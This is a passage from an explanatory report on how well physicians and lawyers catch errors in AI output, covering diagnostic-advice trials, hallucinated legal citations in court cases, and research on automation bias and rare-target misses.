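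However, 69 appears to be the number of all initially correct responses, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so in most of these cases there was probably no bad advice to resist. The scoring also made resistance easy. Physicians could list three diagnoses and got credit if any was correct, so they could add the AI's suggestion without dropping their own. The result is reassuring about using AI when physicians can list several diagnoses, but it is not comparable with CORA's 64.6%. Adoption was lower in the nephrology trial than with CORA, with physicians correcting 85 of the 178 responses (48%) in which they had been wrong and GPT-5 right.

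### When a source seems to support the wrong answer

Developers often add citations so that professionals can check an answer. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians' judgements of the cited sources strongly predicted whether they followed the AI, including when it was wrong.

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
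| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians saw no support for the AI's advice, they rarely gave up a right answer, but they missed two thirds of the chances to correct a wrong one. When they saw support, they switched to the AI's answer in 77% of the cases where it was right and gave up their own right answer in 65% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Physicians were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad when a source looked supportive.

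A source can seem to support an answer because it is about the right disease or drug, even if it doesn't establish the answer. In the chest pain example, the AI might cite a genuine guideline passage that accurately lists cough and chest pain as signs of pneumonia but doesn't rule out a clot. The physician needs to judge whether the passage favours pneumonia over her own diagnosis, which takes more thought than checking that it mentions the symptoms.

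The figures for resistance are based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the 35% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

The cause is also uncertain, because the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer. A physician already convinced by the answer may have rated its sources more generously, so the rating could reflect her change of mind rather than explain it. The instructions repeatedly asked physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but people may not be able to do this. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, which makes them harder to reject and makes it easier to find sources that match them.

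Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this. It would pair right and wrong AI answers with sources that support them, sources that only match the topic, sources that contradict them, or no sources. If physicians abandoned more correct answers when the AI's wrong answer came with a source on the same topic than when it came with none, the source would be causing the harm. Without this comparison, we can't conclude that removing citations would make physicians safer, because it might only make them less likely to adopt correct advice.

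### Doctors with AI against AI alone

Physicians also reject a lot of correct advice, and in some studies the AI alone does better than physicians who have access to it. In the best-known example, which used an older model, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six vignettes (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it outscored physicians without it by 16 points (confidence interval 2 to 30).

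The trial doesn't show that the physicians had the right answer on the screen and ignored it, though some may have. The researchers had refined their own prompt and entered it with each full case, while the physicians wrote whatever they liked. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because answers earned points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do at length in seconds. The result for GPT-4 alone came from only three runs through the six cases.

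In most later trials, AI helped physicians, but physicians using AI rarely outperformed the AI alone. For example, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), physicians who worked with a customised GPT-4 came close to its score.

| Study and model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
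| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | No significant difference from doctors with AI |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout | 71% | 83% | 88%, from the counts above |

The rows use different cases and scoring, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In the nephrology row, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than the physicians who saw its suggestions, so the gap has not disappeared with newer models. Prompting can't explain this gap, because the researchers gave everyone a fixed suggestion.

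One exception is *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 randomized trial in which students with an LLM were more accurate than both the LLM alone and students without it. A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone if they make different mistakes and the person can often tell which answer to trust.

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that physician oversight could soon make AI-assisted care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. Adding the AI improved people's results where they were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone.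 Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the medical evidence comes from simulations. Two of them have a financial interest in the question. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI company that Neal Khosla runs.

The CORA counts show how a reviewer can catch real errors and still reduce accuracy. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. If the physicians' final answers are treated as a review of CORA's, the physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers but ended up wrong in 67 cases where CORA was right. The total fell from 644 right answers to 608.

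More generally, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *r* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer puts right, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Review improves accuracy only if

$$e \times r > (1 - e) \times s$$

With CORA, *r* was about 34% and *s* about 10%. At those rates, review would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time, and CORA was wrong 12.5% of the time. The rates, and therefore the threshold, would change with a different AI or different cases. But the formula shows that as an AI gets better, a reviewer has to become more careful about overriding it, or better at recognising its remaining errors, to improve accuracy.

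This doesn't mean that clinics should let the AI decide. Physicians in the study were answering exam-style questions for themselves, and nobody had told them how accurate CORA was or asked them to intervene only when confident. The count also treats all errors as equal, but a reviewer who prevents one missed clot may do more good than harm even if she makes two minor answers wrong.

Most importantly, vignettes give the physician and the AI the same information. In practice, a physician can examine the patient, notice that he looks much sicker than his notes suggest, or remember something that never reached the record. The doctor in the amlodipine example could catch the error even if the model were better than her at treating blood pressure. Vignette studies remove this advantage, so they probably underestimate what a physician can add, though they don't show by how much.

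### How a better average can include new harm

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two 2026 reviews in which clinicians with LLMs still did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The effects varied widely, and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias.

Wrong advice can do harm even in studies where average accuracy rises. CORA's users adopted correct advice and resisted incorrect advice at almost the same rate, about 64%. Accuracy rose because they had 171 chances to gain from the AI and only 48 to lose. If those numbers had been reversed, the same behaviour would have led to about 31 corrections and 61 abandoned right answers.

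Whether AI advice helps more than it harms therefore depends on who uses it and for which cases. Less experienced physicians have more to gain because they are wrong more often at first, while wrong advice can mislead specialists in more cases they would have diagnosed correctly. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, LLM suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the gains.

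Cusacovich and colleagues found a similar pattern, with AI assistance raising accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowering it by 8 points in the easiest. Some of this is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers defined an easy case as one that physicians in the same study had got right without the AI. A case that looked easy partly by luck would tend to look harder in the group that used the AI, even if the AI had no effect. But it makes sense that the harm would fall on easy cases, because physicians already have the right answer and the AI's advice can only make them less accurate.

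The patients who benefit from the AI's advice are thus often not the ones it harms. A hospital that sees accuracy rise from 71% to 83% can't tell from those two figures whether physicians corrected 87 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 110 and made 23 new ones. To find out, it would have to record each physician's diagnosis before she saw the AI's answer.

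## How well do lawyers catch invented citations?

A lawyer can look up a citation she doubts, which gives her an advantage over a physician who doubts a diagnosis. Yet false citations keep reaching the courts, and nobody seems to have measured what share of them lawyers catch before filing. Most of the evidence comes from cases in which the check failed.

### What a proper check involves

A US case citation packs several facts into one line, and any of them can be wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". After the name come the volume, the series of law reports and the first page, then the pages that support the point (the pincite), the court and the year. The line looks fine, but the case at page 348 of that volume is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

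To check a citation properly, a lawyer needs to answer four questions:

1. Does the case exist? She enters the volume and page in a database and sees whether the name matches, which takes seconds.
2. Does the quotation appear in it? She opens the opinion and searches for the quoted words. This is also quick, but to confirm the pincite she needs a copy with the official page numbers.
3. Does the case support the proposition? She has to read enough of the opinion to know what the court decided, and to be sure that the passage isn't from a dissent or a summary of the losing side's argument.
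4. Is it still good law? A citator, such as Westlaw's KeyCite, lists later decisions that cite the case and flags trouble at once. She may then have to read a later decision to see whether it affects her point.

Liu and colleagues note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that free databases often lack official page numbers. A lawyer without a paid subscription may therefore be unable to finish the second step.

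Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* ranks a plausible false quotation from a real case as the hardest error to detect. Such a quotation is hard to suspect because it resembles what the court wrote, but a lawyer can easily catch it by searching for the exact words. A misdescribed holding from a real case is harder to check, because a citator won't flag it and the lawyer has to read the opinion.

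An AI summary of the opinion is a poor substitute for reading it. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a decision or an AI-generated summary of it. Those with the summary could not answer the assignment's questions correctly or fully. Lawyers might do better, but they would still be checking one AI text against another.

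Two appeals courts appeared to disagree in spring 2026 about the value of mechanically checking citations and quotations. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) compares their rulings. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a federal appeals court wrote that such checking "is easier now than ever", because lawyers can submit a whole brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon court wrote that generating a brief with AI and then simply cite-checking it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law".

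Both can be right. Software has made the first two steps easy, but a brief can pass all four steps and still make a bad argument or omit the case that decides the matter.

### Three checks that failed

In June 2025, the lawyer Steven Feldman asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark lawsuit against his client, Affable Avenue. Fourteen of the 60 cases in his brief did not exist, and several real ones did not contain the words he quoted. Judge Katherine Polk Failla's 2026 opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* describes how he prepared the brief, as far as she could establish.

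Feldman no longer subscribed to Casetext, a legal research service. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he "didn't have the time". Instead he found cases through Google and vLex, a cheaper research tool with AI features. He then ran the brief through AI review three times, using vLex, a citation checker called Paxton AI, and an AI program again. He admitted he had not fully checked the brief's citations himself.

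Feldman suggested that the AI review had introduced the false citations and that he had taken them for corrections. Failla didn't believe him, but either way, no person checked the text after the last AI pass. Feldman had also told a co-defendant's lawyer that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations", so he had reason to know that the lack of a warning was weak evidence that the citations were real.

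He made similar errors twice more while the court was investigating. In one filing, he attributed a quotation to a court decision when it came from a law firm's article about the decision. In a brief, he cited a nonexistent *Himmelstein v. Comcast* instead of the real *Himmelstein* case he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit. He said he had checked that the citations were correct but had not reviewed the substance of the cases. Failla entered judgment against his client.

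Several lawyers reviewed an Illinois brief without catching the invented case law in it. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, in which a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of a post-trial brief. She said she knew that other partners would review her work, and they did. But lead counsel did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. The firm's policy required lawyers to review meticulously any AI output they used. It apparently did not require later reviewers to check that output too, so each person could assume that someone else had looked up the cases.

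The opposing lawyers noticed that one key case appeared to be invented. The firm, which had about 440 lawyers, said an "exhaustive investigation" had traced the citation to one partner, and lead counsel argued that it was a single error among 58 cited cases. The opposing lawyers then found fourteen places where the cited cases did not support the brief's claims, some involving nonexistent quotations and fabricated holdings. They also found hallucinations in two earlier filings.

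Even after a specific warning, the firm admitted to one error, while its opponents found many. Its lawyers may have missed the others, or they may have known about more errors than they disclosed. In December 2025, the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000, partly because the lawyers had misrepresented the extent of the problem.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana personal injury case in which a lawyer used Claude to write a brief. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and he sanctioned the lawyer in May 2026.

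The clerk's review would have counted as a success in a study of only the first draft. But the corrected version was also AI output and needed the same check. What the clerk found was also a reason to distrust every other quotation in the draft. Anyone who searched the opinions for the seven false quotations would probably have found the problem, whether those quotations were new or left over from the first draft.

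### Why the count of court cases gives no detection rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the best-known list of such failures. It had about 1,600 entries in June 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Vaquill counted 885 US entries that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Those involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

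Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Each entry is therefore usually an error that the filer missed and someone later noticed. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of errors that lawyers removed before filing, which leave no public trace, and the number that nobody ever noticed.

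The database would look the same whether lawyers caught most false citations or only a few. Suppose AI tools put false citations in 1,000 draft briefs, and 100 of these briefs end up in the database. If lawyers had fixed the other 900 before filing, they would have caught 90%. If they had fixed only 100, and the other 800 had gone through the courts unnoticed, they would have caught 10%.

Many errors that people notice are also missing from Charlotin's count. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that judges don't mention every false citation they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, which rarely publish them where Charlotin could find them. The rise in entries could come from more use of AI, less careful checking or closer scrutiny by courts. The totals don't show how much each contributed.

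Invented cases are probably also overrepresented in the database, because they are the easiest errors to prove and so the most likely to appear in court records. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

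In the New York case *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein counted only citations that were completely made up. He left out real cases on the right topic even where the lawyer had completely mischaracterised the holding, though he called such citations "grossly misleading". Lawyers stretched precedents long before they had AI, and a judge may treat a stretched reading as weak advocacy instead of a hallucination. Bryan Garner, a writer on legal language, expects stretched readings to make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes as tools improve.

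Lawyers' checking was imperfect before LLMs too. When Liu and colleagues ran an AI citation checker on excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, it found more than ten typographical errors that the lawyers had missed. One brief cited volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. These errors are much less serious than an invented case, but they show that the baseline for judging AI-assisted briefs already includes some citation errors.

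### Studies that counted errors in a known amount of work

The best data on how many false citations lawyers need to catch come from Liu and colleagues, who gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. They checked over 8,000 citations and counted those with no matching case or with the wrong case name. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

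If 6.57% of citations are false and the errors are independent, a draft with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation. The count left out real cases cited for something they do not support, so the reviewer has more errors to catch than this. The newer models also wrote more citations per document and cited less famous cases, which a lawyer is less likely to recognise.

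*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial, counted false material in people's finished work. Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues had 127 law students complete six realistic assignments, such as a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement (LawNext, 2025). Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a vLex tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers (Michigan Law, 2025).

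The students' work contained 11 hallucinations when done with o1-preview and 3 when done with Vincent AI. If every student finished every assignment, about 254 assignments were done with each tool, so the rates were roughly 4.3 and 1.2 hallucinations per 100 assignments. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that the rate with Vincent AI was about the same as without AI, so the students' unaided work probably contained some false material too.

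These low rates are encouraging, but they measure the errors left in the students' work, not how many the students caught. The students may have removed dozens of false citations or none. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare each AI answer with the work the student handed in. The result also can't show whether Vincent AI made fewer mistakes or made them easier to catch by giving users sources to check against.

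With only 14 hallucinations in total, the difference could be due to chance. If both tools were equally prone to hallucinate and each hallucination was independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. Some assignments, such as the non-disclosure agreement, call for few citations, so the rate in a long court brief could be higher. The students also used tools from late 2024 on exercises, without a real client or court deadline.

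Other trials of AI in legal work have mostly tested whether it helps people work faster or better. An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that access to GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more recent trial that did find gains in both speed and accuracy. People used a purpose-built assistant to review debt collection cases for default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. The assistant pointed them to relevant passages with highlights and citations. The trial is good evidence that AI can help people review legal papers, but judging these cases is a different task from catching invented citations in an AI's own draft.

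Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers can't judge how far to rely on AI without knowing how often it fails at legal work, how serious the failures are and how easily they can be detected, and that research barely describes any of these. The most direct remedy would be a legal version of the experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which practising lawyers review drafts containing planted errors. Much of the material already exists in a set that Liu and colleagues built to test software, which has 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain a known error. Having lawyers check these excerpts under realistic conditions would give a detection rate for each kind of error.

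There is a little evidence on how often people check citations at all. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. The paper suggests that students may start to check only after a bad experience, but it could also be that students who check more find more fabrications.

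### When the error is in the judge's own order

Judges and their staff also draft with AI, and they have missed errors in their own orders. *AI In the Courtroom Leads to Epic Disasters, Thousands of Cases 'Rejected'*, from the local radio station 610 KONA, reports that a Mississippi court had to re-examine a case after an AI-assisted order named nonexistent parties, quoted fictional law and cited an invented decision as precedent. The report doesn't explain how the errors were missed.

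The other side and the judge can catch a lawyer's false citation before the judge rules, but the parties may first see a judge's false citation in an order that already binds them. They can appeal or ask the court to correct the order, but a party who has just lost may have to pay for that work.

A false citation can also enter a judgment through a lawyer's brief. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes a court that urged lawyers to flag each other's citation errors, because undetected errors could lead to "an outcome unsupported by law". No count exists of how often this has happened, and the cases most worth knowing about are those that neither the parties nor the judge noticed.

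### The opponent as a second reviewer

A lawyer can usually check a citation against a published record, but a doctor reviewing an AI-drafted note often has no such record. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, Gorenstein wrote that a manual check would have exposed each false citation "instantly".

In litigation, unlike in a hospital, an opposing lawyer can also review the work, and her client benefits if she finds a mistake. Lawyers for other parties may check too. In *Flycatcher*, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman two days after the brief was filed with a list of its false citations, including at least thirteen nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the quoted words. Non-lawyers can also catch errors. *How GenAI is not yet ready for law* (Cringely, 2026) describes a retired Air Force colonel, suing the government over his health coverage, who thought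 a Justice Department brief did not sound like the law it supposedly quoted. He checked and found fabricated quotations.

If the filing lawyer catches a share *d*₁ of the errors and the opponent catches a share *d*₂ of those that remain, then

$$\text{residual error} = \text{AI error rate} \times (1 - d_1) \times (1 - d_2)$$

For illustration, if 10% of citations in drafts were false, the filing lawyer caught 60% of them, and the opponent caught half of the rest, 2% of citations would still be false when the judge read the brief. But the opponent's catch rate, *d*₂, is probably lower after a careful first check, because the invented cases will mostly be gone and the remaining errors will be misdescribed holdings, which are harder for anyone to find.

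Opposing lawyers also miss errors or make their own. The judge found the false quotations in the Louisiana brief, and Keckley (2026) reports a Delaware case in which the court found the invented authorities. In a Mississippi case, Judge Sharion Aycock sanctioned lawyers on both sides for briefs that cited nonexistent cases.

Looking for errors is also expensive. According to National Law Review (2026), Failla awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs in October 2026 to the lawyer who had reported Feldman's citations, reasoning that courts depend on lawyers to raise such problems. The figures imply about 73 hours of work at $575 an hour, including time spent on the fee request. Few opponents can count on recovering such costs, and people who represent themselves often have no access to a commercial database.

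Much legal work also never reaches an opponent or a judge. If a law firm sends a client a memo that misdescribes a case, the client may sign a contract or drop a claim because of it. Like the patient who receives the amlodipine message, the client relies on the sender to have checked the text.

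## Why do careful people miss errors in AI output?

Carelessness explains some missed errors, such as the false quotations in the Louisiana brief that a lawyer filed without reviewing, but not why physicians whose only task was to review 18 replies missed two thirds of the bad ones. Psychologists have studied similar failures for decades in people who monitor aircraft systems, screen baggage or read mammograms, and have found several causes that affect people trying to do the job well.

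### Attention drifts from a system that seems to work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people each flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice the malfunctions it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

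After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught them very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

The experiment suggests that people watch a system less closely once its behaviour seems settled, and that changes in its reliability keep them watching. It is often cited as evidence that people stop checking reliable machines, but it didn't quite test that, because the steady group included people whose routine was consistently poor.

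In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain such results by how people divide their limited attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to one that a machine appears to be handling. This is often sensible, because the other tasks need the attention more, but the person may miss a failure by the machine while busy elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices do this, and that practice alone does not prevent it.

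They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. On this view, a doctor could open her visit note and still not take in the line about stopping amlodipine, because reading the draft has already shaped what she expects to find.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

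The readers' gaze changed much less than their sensitivity, which fell by almost half. With the AI, they made about 6% fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47, and each fixation was about 4% shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Readers may therefore have looked at many of the missed cancers and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them. It's impossible to tell from these averages, because a reader could scan an image at a normal pace and still never look at the cancer.

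The AI's false alarms did less harm. Readers cleared 39% of the healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked when they read them with the AI, and 21% without it. So readers called fewer mammograms suspicious in the second round, with the AI, whether it had missed a cancer or raised a false alarm. Part of the drop in sensitivity could therefore reflect a general shift towards saying "normal". The pilot is too small to separate that shift from the effect of the AI's misses.

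### People miss what they rarely see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

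The usual explanation, which Cox (2026) describes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up sooner on images that look empty. Both habits usually work, because when 99 images out of 100 are empty, "nothing here" is nearly always right.

Boredom may matter more than this account suggests. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. But they relied on people's own reports and did not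 control who daydreamed, so the evidence for a causal link is fairly weak.

People can miss things because they are rare, and trying harder doesn't seem to prevent this. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that around half of the cancers missed in breast screening might be missed because cancer is rare, even when the image is good and the radiologist is doing her job properly.

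People also seem more likely to miss the kinds of target that appear least often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may simply have been harder to see. But if the same holds for AI drafts, a doctor who corrects the tone of several replies a day could still overlook one that misses a blood clot, because she might see that error only once a year.

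### How a better AI can lower the detection rate

If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, a more accurate AI will lead them to miss a larger share of the errors that remain, though not necessarily a larger number.

Suppose that reviewers of AI drafts missed errors at the same rates as Wolfe's searchers missed tools. This is only an illustration, since reading a message differs from searching a picture. For 1,000 drafts, the numbers would be:

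| | AI wrong half the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 500 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 7% | 30% |
| Wrong drafts that the reviewer sends | 35 | 3 |

The detection rate falls from 93% to 70%, yet the residual error falls from 3.5% to 0.3%. The AI makes 50 times fewer errors, and the reviewer misses a share of them that is only about four times larger. If the error rate goes from *e*₁ to *e*₂ and the miss rate from *m*₁ to *m*₂, residual error falls whenever

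$$\frac{m_2}{m_1} < \frac{e_1}{e_2}$$

A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so reviewers who already miss many errors have less room to get worse. The physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed about two thirds of the bad drafts, so their miss rate could rise by half at most. If a new model made over a third fewer errors, fewer bad messages would reach patients even if the physicians stopped reading the drafts. But if a reviewer misses only 7% of errors, her miss rate could rise fourteenfold, which would cancel the benefit of a much larger improvement in the AI.

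This arithmetic gives all errors equal weight. If a better model mostly removes trivial mistakes, the total can fall while the number of dangerous messages rises, because a bored reviewer misses more of them. A hospital might also start using the drafts for harder messages as they improve.

### A suggestion can replace the reader's own judgement

People can miss errors even when they are common. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI. The AI suggested a category for each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and it was wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse on those images.

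| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The supposed AI was an image reader, not an LLM. The study also had no condition without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so 82.3% doesn't measure how well very experienced radiologists would have done alone. The gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

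Experience helped in this experiment, but it doesn't always. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that flags possible cancers. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. The best readers already judged more cases correctly, so prompts could fix fewer of their mistakes and had more chances to mislead them.

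Roy and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians human-written advice, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy by about the same amount whether or not it carried the AI label. This supports the argument by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that wrong information harms diagnosis whatever its source.

A doctor may not notice when AI leads her to a wrong answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less taxing, even when their answer changed from right to wrong. Confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A doctor who checks a draft only when she feels unsure will therefore skip some of the drafts that most need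 checking.

### Reading is easy and checking is hard

When people write about something they don't understand, a muddled sentence or a misspelled name can show a reviewer where to look. Fluent LLM text mostly lacks these clues.

Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians think aloud while they used LLM tools on complex vignettes. The clinicians often typed in a detailed description of the case, scanned the answer for one detail that confirmed their view, and moved on. They engaged more critically when the researchers changed the set-up, for example by showing the AI's reasoning as a diagram. This suggests the format encouraged skimming, but the study was small and qualitative, and the researchers did not vary how fluent the text was or measure how many errors the clinicians missed.

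Fluent text does more harm because checking it takes longer than reading it. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) concluded from earlier studies that automation bias depends on how much mental work it takes to verify a machine's output. This challenged the standard view, based largely on cockpit research, that the bias arises when people do several tasks at once. They found it in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify.

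A reviewer can read the amlodipine draft in a few seconds, but to check it they have to suspect that the medication list is wrong, find the right line in last week's note and decide which record to believe. To fully verify one of GPT-5's answers about the GDPR, a lawyer would have to look up about 18 claims. Partial checks can also mislead reviewers, as they did when CORA's sources appeared to support its wrong answers.

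A reviewer can reasonably skip some of these checks if errors are rare enough, but she usually doesn't know the error rate and seldom hears about errors she missed. A bad draft she sent last month looks to her like a good one, so her experience tends to make the AI seem more reliable than it is.

The evidence on verification complexity is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that warns of prescribing errors. Between 52% and 66% of participants acted on a false warning, depending on the scenario, and people also missed more errors when the software failed to warn them. Neither complex tasks nor interruptions affected these results, although the researchers expected both to make them worse. This doesn't refute Lyell and Coiera, because a more complex prescription may not be harder to verify if the participant can look up the drug in the same reference.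 It does show that making the work harder is not enough to increase deference. Lyell and Coiera also caution that few of the studies they reviewed tested automation bias statistically against a control condition.

### Reviewers can rely on each other

A second reviewer helps most when she checks the work as if no one else had. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of errors and misses 40%. Two who each catch 60% independently would miss only 16%. But if each assumes the other is being careful and relaxes enough to catch only 35%, together they miss about 42%, slightly more than the single careful reviewer. This may have happened with the Illinois brief, where each partner left the citations to someone else.

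Laboratory results support the worry that adding a second reviewer may not help. Parasuraman and Manzey's review covers research on pilots in which a second crew member did not reduce automation bias. In visual search, Wolfe's group had two people work together on the same images, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this did not help them find more rare targets. These results don't show that a second reviewer is useless, because people who work side by side can influence each other in ways that separate reviewers can't.

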